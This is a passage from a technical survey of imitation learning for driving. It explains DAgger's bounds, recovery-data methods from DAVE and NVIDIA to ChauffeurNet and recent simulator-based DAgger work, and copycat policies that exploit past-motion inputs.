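where $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner's current policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a 2025 textbook, explains the mixture as a random choice at each step: the textbook's selector applies the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's otherwise. Sharing control helps in early rounds, when a poor policy might spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

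The expert's share has to shrink towards zero, because the finished policy will act alone. Even with $\beta_i=0.01$, the expert would act at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes, and could rescue the learner from situations it needs to learn about. Ross and colleagues found that letting the expert act throughout the first round and never again often worked best.

### Why DAgger's bound is linear

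The proof treats DAgger as a case of online learning. In each round, an online learning algorithm chooses a policy before it receives the loss function that scores it. The algorithm's average regret is the difference between its average loss over all the rounds and that of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if the loss function keeps changing.

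In DAgger the scoring changes because the learner does. The loss in round $i$ measures disagreement with the expert on the states that the acting policy reached:

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\bigl[\ell(s,\pi)\bigr].$$

Retraining on all the data selects the policy that would have done best over every round so far. Online-learning researchers call this method Follow-the-Leader, and had already shown that it has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. If the learner acts alone, it follows that after $N$ rounds

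$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\le\epsilon_N+\gamma_N ,$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on all the data and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret. The left-hand side averages each policy's error on the states that it reached itself. At least one policy must do no worse than the average, so DAgger has found a policy with a small error in the situations its own actions create. (Letting the expert share control adds another term, which also disappears if the expert's share shrinks fast enough.)

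A small error rate can still be expensive if a single error is a disaster. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the expert takes over for the last step of the episode, then for the last two steps, and so on until the expert drives the whole way. Each change replaces one of the learner's actions with the expert's, and the expert drives from there on in both cases. The cost therefore changes by at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step. Adding up all $T$ changes gives

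$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that does not grow with $T$. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the main term in DAgger's bound is 0.1 if a mistake adds 1 to the total loss, and 0.5 if it adds 5. If the expert cannot recover at all, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the term rises to 10, the same as the bound for cloning. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a wrong step in a flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. A walker may misstep equally often in both places, but DAgger's bound is low only in the field, where a misstep is easy to correct.

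The error rates in the two bounds also differ. Cloning has to match the expert only on the expert's own states, whereas DAgger needs one policy that also fits the off-centre states in the collection. A simple policy may not do both well, and $\epsilon_N$ will then be larger than the cloning error. Pomerleau had kept his image shifts small for a similar reason. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which excludes most neural networks, including ALVINN, although researchers use DAgger with them anyway.

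### A kart on a floating track

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. When it fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a human expert demonstrated the steering with a joystick.

The learner was simpler than ALVINN. Five times a second, it reduced the game image to 25 by 19 pixels with three colour values each, multiplied each of the 1,425 values by a weight, and added the results to get a steering value. Each round added about 1,000 examples, or one lap, and the researchers ran 20 rounds.

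Behavior cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were very similar and the extra ones contained little about recovering from mistakes. The policy trained with SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and did not fall off at all after 15.

This is strong evidence that the missing situations caused the falls. Every method used the same simple type of learner, and a few laps of labelled bad driving helped more than ten more laps of good driving. The result does not show how the learner would handle unfamiliar roads, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same track.

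They also tested *Super Mario Bros.*, with randomly generated stages and a planning program as the expert. The program could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, so it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because no recording showed how to get away from one. With DAgger, it learned to free itself. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and DAgger's average distance was 2,980 when the learner had full control after the first round and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. The difference is small, but Ross and colleagues suggested that occasional help from the expert freed Mario sooner, which produced fewer near-identical examples of being stuck.

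A third test used handwriting recognition, which usually involves no self-caused shift. Ross and colleagues introduced a mild form of it by having a program read words one letter at a time and use its previous answer as a clue to the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous letter, with the correct letter always supplied in training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained the program on its own previous answers, including mistakes, and reached 85.5%.

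DAgger corrects only the distribution shift that the learner causes. On Pomerleau's training highway, it would have added views from new positions, but all of them would still have shown grass on the left, so the bridge would have been just as unfamiliar.

### Getting labels without a crash

DAgger gets its most useful data when the learner is driving badly, so someone has to let that happen. The kart could fall off its track without harm, but a van that leaves the road may be too damaged to collect more data.

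Labelling is also hard for people. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees how the vehicle responds and adjusts. During DAgger's labelling the wheel has no effect, so a person who steers left may see the van continue to the right, turn the wheel further, and record a correction that is much too sharp. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe this in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* as a mentally demanding task that requires quick responses without feedback, and consider it impractical in many settings. Pomerleau's shifted images avoided both problems because the person stayed in control.

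A program can sometimes replace the human expert. *Deep AutoRally* proposes using DAgger to train a driving network to imitate a slow but very capable controller. The controller can use satellite positioning and heavy computation that the finished network will not have. This approach requires a good controller to begin with, but the controller only has to work during training.

Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a person supervise the learner and take over when it gets into trouble, which can prevent a crash. The program records the person's actions only while the person is in control, so they see the effects of their steering as they normally would. But the person decides which states get labels by choosing when to take over, so the data can lack the early part of a drift, before it looked dangerous. DAgger's proof assumes labels for all the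 states the learner reaches, so it does not directly cover HG-DAgger.

DART, a method that Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the expert in control throughout but adds random disturbances to the expert's actions. The expert corrects the resulting deviations, and the program records the action the expert intended, without the disturbance. This removes one of Pomerleau's objections to deliberate swerves, because the added disturbances cause the swerves, so the driver's recorded action is a correction and nobody has to switch learning off.

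For example, suppose a driver removes half of any sideways offset at each step. Without disturbances, the van soon settles in the centre, and the recordings contain almost no recovery examples. If the machine adds a random offset with a standard deviation of 20 cm at each step, the recorded positions have a standard deviation of about 23 cm, and each is paired with the driver's intended correction. The disturbances need to be about as large as the learner's own errors will be. If they are too small, the data won't cover those errors, while disturbances that are too large endanger the driver and fill the data with unlikely positions.

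### When cloning is enough

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and cloning often works much better. According to Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, a 2024 analysis by Foster and colleagues shows that the length of the task may not harm cloning at all if the learner minimizes the log-loss, which penalizes it for giving the expert's action a low probability. Language models normally train with this loss.

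A simplified version of the argument counts whole episodes instead of steps. Suppose the learner chooses among $M$ policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The learner has $n$ recorded episodes and discards every policy that disagrees with any of them. A policy that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $\delta$ of episodes survives this test with probability

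$$(1-\delta)^n\le e^{-\delta n}.$$

There are at most $M$ such policies, so with 95% probability every survivor departs from the expert in no more than a fraction

$$\delta=\frac{\ln(20M)}{n}$$

of episodes. With a million policies and 1,000 recordings, this is 1.7%, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

The extra cost is then at most $\delta$ times the worst possible cost of an episode. If the worst outcome is a single crash with a fixed cost, the bound doesn't depend on the episode's length. If every step can cost 1, the bound is $\delta T$, which is linear in $T$. This is consistent with the quadratic bound. If each failed episode contains one disagreement with the expert on the expert's own path, the error rate per step is $\epsilon=\delta/T$, so $\epsilon T^2$ also equals $\delta T$. The bound grows quadratically when $\epsilon$ stays fixed as the task gets longer, but here $\epsilon$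 falls.

The most important assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's behavior. A small network may be unable to, and a driver may react to something seen through a side window, outside the camera's view. In those cases, more recordings cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies such learners and uses interaction to avoid the quadratic growth of errors under cloning.

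Spencer and colleagues classified imitation problems by difficulty. In their easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and plain cloning works given enough data. They found that the benchmarks commonly used to compare imitation methods fell in this regime, so good results on them were weak evidence that a method would work on harder tasks such as driving. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and reaches states the expert never visits, so it must interact with the expert.

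Between the two lies a regime where the learner is imperfect but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning is at most

$$\min\bigl(T\,C\,u\,\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon\bigr).$$

With 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand, $u=2$ and $C=5$, the bound is 1 instead of 10. If the expert never visits one of the learner's states, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains. Spencer and colleagues proposed estimating the learner's states in a simulator and giving more weight to the recorded examples that resemble them, without asking the expert anything further.

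### Steering is a continuous action

The arguments so far are based on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. This makes sense for a chess move or a button press, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. If the learner chooses a turning radius of 100.1 metres and the expert chose 100, that counts as an error, although the difference hardly matters. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets ever closer to the expert's actions with more data but almost never matches one exactly. Its error rate is therefore 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless.

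This problem affects DAgger less. If the loss is the steering error itself, Ross and colleagues' proof applies directly to the squared difference between two angles, and the total loss still grows linearly with $T$. For learners trained only on recordings, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances normally die out.

An invented vehicle illustrates part of the difficulty. If nobody steers, it halves its sideways offset $x$ at each step. Steering by $u_t$ changes the offset according to

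$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+b\,u_t ,$$

where $b$ is 1 for normal steering and −1 for steering connected the wrong way round. An expert on the normal vehicle uses $u_t=-x_t$, and an expert on the reversed one uses $u_t=x_t$. In both cases the next offset is $-0.5\,x_t$, so the vehicle soon returns to the centre. But if the policy for normal steering controls the reversed vehicle, the offset becomes $1.5\,x_t$, and one millimetre grows to almost a metre in 17 steps. If both experts stay exactly in the centre, their recordings contain only zeros and cannot show which vehicle the learner will have to drive.

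A cautious learner could avoid the danger here by not steering at all. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a pair of systems in which doing nothing would be a poor imitation of the expert's recorded actions. The learner cannot both imitate well and be sure of keeping the vehicle stable, because the recordings do not identify the system. For any method that produces a smooth policy without memory, and with at most a fixed amount of random noise, some system in their family makes the error in use at least proportional to

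$$1.05^{T}\,\epsilon_n ,$$

up to a ceiling. Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's states with $n$ recordings. The multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

They also tested several methods on a system of this kind. Ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. It improved further with action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions and carries them out without checking the results. But taking no action eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable by itself. The test was deliberately hard and artificial, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

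Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in errors. They also proved that plain cloning keeps the growth of errors limited if the expert stabilizes the system and the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. This second result supports the reasoning behind DART and Pomerleau's shifted images. In the invented vehicle, even a few recorded offsets to either side would show which way the expert steers.

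The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the actions and the data:

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the extra cost with $T$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed rate of disagreement per step, no recovery | Quadratic in the worst case |
| Ross and colleagues | Expert labels the learner's states and can recover cheaply | Linear |
| Foster and colleagues | Learner can represent the expert and match its actions | None if the worst cost of an episode is fixed |
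| Simchowitz and colleagues, narrow data | Continuous actions, smooth policy without memory | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, spread data | Continuous actions, expert stabilizes the system | Limited |

The exponential result is the most relevant warning for a cloned driver, because driving has continuous actions and a careful driver produces data from a narrow range of situations. A road vehicle also lacks the self-centring that made it safe to do nothing in the example. If it points slightly towards the verge and nobody steers, it will continue towards the verge.

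Dividing steering into a fixed set of choices does not automatically make the easier theory apply again, because the rounding errors can compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that the method of division matters. With simple bins and a smooth policy, the rounding error when the policy is in control stays comparable to the error on the expert's states. Some learned divisions fit the expert's recordings closely but can produce much larger errors when the policy is in control.

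The controller that carries out a policy's actions can also affect the risk of failure. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses robots whose motors push towards a commanded position. The bound on failure depends on the policy's error on held-out recordings multiplied by how much the controller amplifies errors. The bound is loosest for stiff, lightly damped settings and tightest for soft, heavily damped ones, so choosing settings by held-out error alone can favour the wrong ones.

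Action chunking has become common in robotics. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) disputes the popular explanation that chunking limits compounding errors because the policy makes fewer decisions. In the paper's analysis, a policy that decides at every step, but from an older state, gets the same reduction in compounding error as one that uses chunks. The benefit seems to come from reacting less to deviations the policy has just caused. That can help when deviations fade by themselves, but a van drifting towards a ditch needs a prompt correction.

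*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested how often deviations fade. The researchers introduced action errors at individual states and measured whether the effects grew or shrank, both when the robot finished its planned chunk of actions and when it replanned. Clearly stable states were uncommon, and growth was common where the measurements were conclusive. The researchers concluded that a policy that must react to its own errors should train on deviations explicitly, because ordinary imitation does not reliably teach recovery.

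## Recovery data for deep driving networks, 2004 to 2026

Pomerleau made recovery examples by altering camera images, and DAgger collects them by having an expert show what to do in situations the learner has reached. Researchers who built larger driving networks tried versions of both methods. As their datasets grew from a few hours of driving to hundreds of thousands of hours, some asked whether enough ordinary driving would make recovery examples unnecessary.

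### A model truck that learned to avoid obstacles

DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle) was a radio-controlled off-road truck about 50 cm long, with two cameras at the front. According to NYU's project page, Yann LeCun and a small team of engineers worked on it from September 2003 to June 2004. A convolutional network with about 72,000 weights received a pair of images from the cameras and computed how far to steer left or right.

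LeCun, Muller and colleagues collected the data for *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* by having a person drive a truck with a joystick while wearing video goggles that showed the view from one of its cameras. The driver went straight until an obstacle was close and then steered around it, always turning at about the same distance. After 17 days in parks, backyards and construction areas, the team had 95,000 pairs of images for training and 32,000 for testing.

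The driver's consistency kept contradictory examples out of the data, but probably also meant the network saw few late turns. On the test recordings, its choice of left, straight or right differed from the driver's in 35.8% of images. This figure is a poor guide to how often it crashed, because either way round an obstacle may be fine, and a turn that starts slightly early counts as an error. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAVE averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex environments, or about ten seconds at its usual speed of two metres per second.

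Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) describes a January 2004 attempt to collect more useful training examples by letting the trained network drive. A person placed the truck facing obstacles and corrected the steering only when it was clearly wrong. After retraining with about 24,000 images from these drives, the network drove straight ahead and hardly ever avoided obstacles.

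The engineers blamed an imbalance in the data. The person left the network alone most of the time, so most of the labels matched what it was already doing, usually going straight. In a second attempt, they gave weight only to images where the person had intervened. The network improved, but it still drove worse than the one trained on ordinary human driving.

This was close to human-gated DAgger, which came 15 years later. Unlike human-gated DAgger, the earlier attempt treated the network's steering as correct whenever the person did not object. The experiment is weak evidence against interactive training, because the team had also changed the network to predict sensor readings, many of those readings were missing, and a scratched windshield blurred the centre of the images. But it did show that a few corrections can have almost no effect if the rest of the data teaches the network to drive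 straight.

### Side cameras on a road car

Two of DAVE's engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in 2015 and worked on a successor for public roads. By March 2016, the NVIDIA team had recorded about 72 hours of driving in sun, rain, fog and snow, by day and by night. They trained a convolutional network with 250,000 weights on the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, and included extra images of bends so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

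Their car had three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the centre camera would have recorded with the car further to one side. In their 2020 retrospective, Bojarski and colleagues describe a first trial with three GoPro cameras attached to a car with suction cups. A network learned to tell which camera had taken each picture, so the images evidently contained enough information to work out the sideways position.

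Pomerleau's altered images distorted upright objects, but a side camera captures them without distortion. Two side cameras provide only two shifts and no rotations, so the NVIDIA team created all other views by altering the image from the nearest camera. They treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. They labelled each image with the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and heading in two seconds, close to Pomerleau's look-ahead time. They drew the shifts and rotations from a bell curve with twice the spread they had measured in human driving.

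Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a simulator built from recorded videos. The simulator altered each frame to match wherever the network had steered the car. Whenever the car was more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The researchers assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, which covers taking the wheel, re-centring the car and restarting the system. For $n$ interventions in $t$ seconds, the autonomy score was

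$$\left(1-\frac{6n}{t}\right)\times 100\% .$$

Ten interventions in ten minutes would therefore give a score of 90%.

On a typical road test in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each intervention takes six seconds, that means about one intervention every five minutes. The network also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without an intervention.

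The road tests are stronger evidence than the simulator results, because the simulator made its off-centre views by the same method as the training data. A network that steered by visual traces of that method, as one of Pomerleau's had done with the smeared lane line, might have done well in the simulator and badly on the road. The NVIDIA team wrote that without recovery examples the car would slowly drift off the road, but they did not report testing a network trained without them.

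### ChauffeurNet's perturbed paths

Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, did make that comparison, and with far more data. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, used about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving or 20 times what NVIDIA had recorded. (Their abstract gives the number as 30 million.)

ChauffeurNet received a top-down drawing of the scene instead of camera images. A separate system interpreted the sensor data and drew the lanes, traffic lights and planned route, with other road users as boxes. The network predicted the car's path over the next two seconds, and a controller steered along it. Even with this simplified input, a policy trained by plain cloning would get stuck behind or hit a car parked on a narrow street, although there was room to pass.

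Recovery examples were easy to produce from the drawings, because a program can move a box on a map without distorting the lane lines. The researchers took a recorded path, kept its start and end, moved a point near the middle by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned the car at that point by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the new position, so that the second half of the path led back to where the driver had gone. They discarded paths that bent too sharply and gave the rest a tenth of the weight of real examples, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

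Some of the new paths ran into other cars or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose and added penalties for such events. Let $B(x,y)$ be the network's estimate of how likely its car is to cover a given pixel of the drawing, and let $O(x,y)$ be 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. For a drawing of $W$ by $H$ pixels, the collision penalty is

$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B(x,y)\,O(x,y),$$

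which grows as the predicted position overlaps other road users. A similar penalty applies to overlap with anything that is not road.

On ordinary recordings these penalties soon stop having any effect. The human driver never hit anything, so once the network predicts roughly the driver's path, the overlap is close to zero. The perturbed paths keep the penalties active, but they also create a conflict, because imitation training rewards the network for following a path into a parked car while the collision penalty discourages it. The researchers addressed this with imitation dropout, which switches off imitation for a random half of the examples.

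The simulator tests compared five versions of the network. In the recovery test, the car approached a bend off centre and at an angle to the lane, with 20 combinations of position and speed. The parked-car test also had 20 cases, made from four locations and five starting speeds.

| Training | Recovery test | Parked-car test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning only | Never recovered | Hit the car about half the time, sometimes got stuck |
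| With perturbed paths | Recovered in the slower half | Hit the car about half the time |
| With penalties as well | Recovered in the slower half | Hit the car about half the time |
| With penalties and half the weight on imitation | Always recovered | Hit the car about half the time |
| With penalties and imitation dropout | Always recovered | Hit the car in 10% of cases |

Perturbed paths produced the first improvement in recovery, since the clone never recovered without them. But they did not prevent collisions with the parked car, because steering back to the middle of the lane, which corrects drift, leads to a collision if something is parked there. To pass the parked car, the network had to leave the demonstrated path, and only the version with imitation dropout did this reliably. Some of that version's remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because in the hardest cases the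 car approached too fast to steer around the parked one.

In a third test, with a slow car ahead, the network trained with imitation dropout twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. The version that gave imitation less weight did better. With 20 cases per test, small differences between versions mean little, but the difference between never and always recovering is convincing.

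In open-loop tests on 10,000 examples of ordinary human driving, by contrast, the plain clone's predictions were closer to the driver's path than those of the version with imitation dropout. When the researchers tested the clone on perturbed examples, its errors were larger than those of the version trained with perturbed paths. An open-loop test can therefore detect that a network has not learned to recover, if the test includes off-centre situations.

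The final network also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. As a further precaution, the researchers hid the car's past motion from all five versions of the network in half the training examples.

### Whether more driving data is enough

ChauffeurNet's sixty days of driving might have been too little. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for this view. The team, also at Waymo, had 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet. They trained 84 networks with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters to predict the movements of several road users at once. Like ChauffeurNet, these networks received an already interpreted scene instead of camera images.

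The researchers then had the networks drive a given route in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the network caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As training compute increased, both the number of failures and the open-loop errors fell, roughly following a power law. Baniodeh and colleagues concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggested that earlier studies had found otherwise because those studies compared networks with different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

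In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained networks with a simple design to produce a path directly from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The open-loop error kept falling up to the largest dataset. In a simulator, the average distance the car drove before leaving the road increased only up to 256 hours of data, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Increasing the data 32-fold beyond that made no clear difference, and neither did using a larger planning component or altering the training images to look more like the simulator.

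Naumann and colleagues partly blamed situations missing from the training data and suggested adding recovery paths or using DAgger. NVIDIA's 2016 network had driven 10 miles of real highway after training on less than 72 hours of data with recovery examples. A simulator and a real road are too different for a direct comparison, but the two results suggest that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. The 2025 result is also limited to two highway scenarios with little traffic.

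The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. At 100 km/h, a car takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, so a network that leaves the road after a kilometre on average could pass many of Waymo's 30-second tests. Waymo's definition of failure also had no separate criterion for leaving the road. Failures can fall steadily while many remain, and the curve that Baniodeh and colleagues fitted levels off above zero.

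Another possible explanation comes from theory. Waymo's networks chose among a fixed set of small movements and learned by minimizing a form of log-loss, as in Foster and colleagues' analysis. NVIDIA's networks predicted continuous coordinates, for which the worst-case results are much less favourable. But the studies also differed in their inputs and amount of data, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

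Later work supports the idea that the form of the output matters. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared a planner that outputs a single path with a diffusion planner. In closed-loop tests, the single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner did slightly worse with little data but kept improving at a constant rate up to the largest dataset. But *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for diffusion planners in photorealistic simulators, so more data can improve a planner's driving without closing that gap.

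### Training on the network's own driving

These newer simulators also made DAgger practical for large camera-based networks. NVIDIA's AlpaSim uses 3D reconstructions of recorded drives to render what the cameras would show wherever the network steers, and simulated crashes do no damage. The remaining difficulty is finding an expert that can label hundreds of thousands of unusual situations.

In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) trained an expert by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The expert practised in a fast simulator that provides a map and the positions of other vehicles but no images. They then let a camera-based network drive in AlpaSim, placed the expert in each situation the network reached, and used the expert's path from there as the label.

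They applied this method to two existing networks, LTFv6 and VaVAM, and compared it with further training to imitate human drives. The open-loop error is the average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds.

| | LTFv6 open-loop error | LTFv6 driving score | VaVAM open-loop error | VaVAM driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 4.34 m | 26.5% | 6.78 m | 3.9% |
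| After further cloning | 0.60 m | 12.8% | 4.43 m | 25.2% |
| After training on its own driving | 1.67 m | 41.8% | 6.20 m | 37.1% |

Cloning cut LTFv6's open-loop error by 86% but halved its driving score. It helped VaVAM a great deal, so human recordings can be useful. For both networks, though, the version with the lowest open-loop error did not drive best. A method that kept the network's practice drives close to the recorded human path scored in between, at 32.9% and 30.7%.

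The improved LTFv6 was still far from safe. It caused collisions in 23.4% of the test scenes, up from 10.2% for the original network, and averaged only 430 metres between infractions, though that was nearly twice as far as before.

Before relying on an expert's demonstration, *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which uses the driving simulator CARLA, simulates the car's motion to estimate whether the expert can still recover from the situation. It also matches the expert's field of view to the learner's, so the labels do not depend on things the learner's camera cannot show. Its tests showed large gains on long drives and in unfamiliar conditions, but the estimate of whether the expert can recover is approximate.

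Another option is to train the camera-based network itself with reinforcement learning after it has learned the basics by imitation. The network then finds corrections by trial and error, so nobody has to specify them. *AXE* (2026) applies a penalty and ends the run when the car collides or leaves the road. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the path proposed by the imitation-trained network and learns adjustments to it.

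The drawback is the computation the simulator needs to draw new camera images for every attempt. *AXE* reduced this by letting the network act twice a second instead of ten times. In a separate comparison without camera images, Da Col and colleagues found that learning from their artificial expert worked as well as reinforcement learning and needed about a thousandth of the simulated driving.

### Turns that look solved

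Many researchers still develop driving networks on NAVSIM, a benchmark that mainly scores four-second plans made from recorded frames. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked whether networks that score well there can make an ordinary turn at a junction. Four leading networks succeeded on 86–95% of turns when judged by their plans on NAVSIM. When six leading networks had to drive turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 36% on average, even though the criterion was less strict. Most failures did not involve other traffic.

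Small heading errors were enough to cause some of the failures. Each of the three networks tested failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it normally passed when the car was rotated four degrees to one particular side as it entered the junction. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. Conversely, correcting each plan by the car's current heading error fixed about half of the failed turns.

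NAVSIM's second version partly addresses this by adding plans made from views near the human driver's later position. In *DriveZero* (2026), adding simulated data from outside the usual range of human driving lowered the score on the recorded views by 1.8 points but raised the score on the added, displaced views by 8.3. Even in NAVSIM's second version, the network never plans from a view that its own earlier plan produced.

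Gao and colleagues then trained a network to turn. They started with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software designed for lane keeping, and adjusted only 5% of its parameters. In AlpaSim, the network passed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on recorded drives, and 76% after DAgger. It also improved in two simulators not used in its training, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Without the examples from the network's own driving, the final pass rates were 9 to 15 points lower, so recorded drives accounted for much of the gain but not all of it.

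Gao, Liu and colleagues (*Lao Siji*, 2026) adapted the same software for NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge and came third, ahead of most entries built on much larger general-purpose models. The final training took one hour on a single graphics processor. Training for longer or imitating human recordings either did not measurably improve the driving or made it worse.

*LaWanle* also tested recovery examples of the older kind. The researchers pushed the car off its line at a turn, labelled the way back, and continued training the network already trained with DAgger. In 27 tests in which they pushed the car off course, the new network completed 23 turns, while a control network trained for equally long without the new data completed 14. On turns without a push, the recovery examples brought no improvement over the control in any of the three simulators.

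The artificial deviations apparently did not match the network's own. Pomerleau's structured noise had a similar limit. This network had already learned from its own mistakes, so such examples might help one trained only on human driving. This network still failed about a quarter of the turns in AlpaSim, although the recorded human drivers had completed all of them.

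## Past motion as a shortcut in driving networks, 2018 to 2026

A single camera image does not show how fast a car is moving or whether the vehicle ahead is braking. Designers therefore often give a driving network the car's speed, its recent path or several past images too. The network can also use these inputs to infer what the expert did a moment earlier. Drivers seldom change their actions from one moment to the next, so repeating the last action is usually right in the recordings. The network may therefore learn to copy the last action, a risk that ALVINN's feedback unit also carried in 1988.

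### Why repeating the last action scores well

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds, while a network chooses between braking and accelerating ten times a second. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong on only one of the 600 steps (0.17%), when the light turns green. A policy that responds to the light and is right 99% of the time makes six times as many errors, so training and open-loop tests both favour the policy that ignores the light. But when that policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action instead of the expert's. It keeps braking after the light turns green, so the car never starts and the policy is wrong on all 300 remaining steps.

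The example is adapted from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which calls such a policy a copycat. On recordings, a copycat's error rate is the share of steps at which the expert changes actions. Recording 20 steps a second instead of 10 would halve the error rate without improving the driving.

A network can learn to copy the driver's previous action without receiving that action as an input. If two successive images are identical or the speed reading is zero, the car is standing still, so the driver was probably braking.

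*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) reports the *Grand Theft Auto V* experiment described earlier, in which the policy that received the car's recent path matched the recordings better but drove worse. The earlier table gives the average distance between interventions, presumably in metres, and the rates of interventions and collisions per 100 metres. The policy without the path averaged 269 metres between interventions, although its rate of 1.30 would mean one every 77 metres. The two measures probably differ because the researchers averaged over separate drives. The game's own driving program intervened when the car was stuck or had stood still for 30 seconds, so the intervention figures partly measure failures to restart.

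The result also held when Wang and colleagues drew the overhead view with north at the top instead of the direction of travel. Adding the car's recent path improved perplexity on recordings from 0.969 to 0.853 but cut the distance between interventions from 236 to 97. Adding a road map instead made driving somewhat worse without improving perplexity, so the misleading gain came specifically from the car's own history. It appeared even though both policies trained on recovery examples, which the team had collected by disturbing the expert's driving every 30 seconds.

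### The brake light and the previous action

De Haan and colleagues explained such results as causal confusion, in which a policy treats an effect or by-product of the expert's action as its cause. They illustrated it with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian appears on the road, the light is off, so the network does not brake and the light stays off. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing the pedestrian to decide when to brake.

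To test the idea, they added the previous action to the inputs in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

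All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance or never matched it. In *Pong*, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out error and the game score.

These experiments are good evidence that the extra input caused the failures, because nothing else differed between the networks. They do not show how often a real camera image contains such a convenient cue, since the researchers had added the number themselves.

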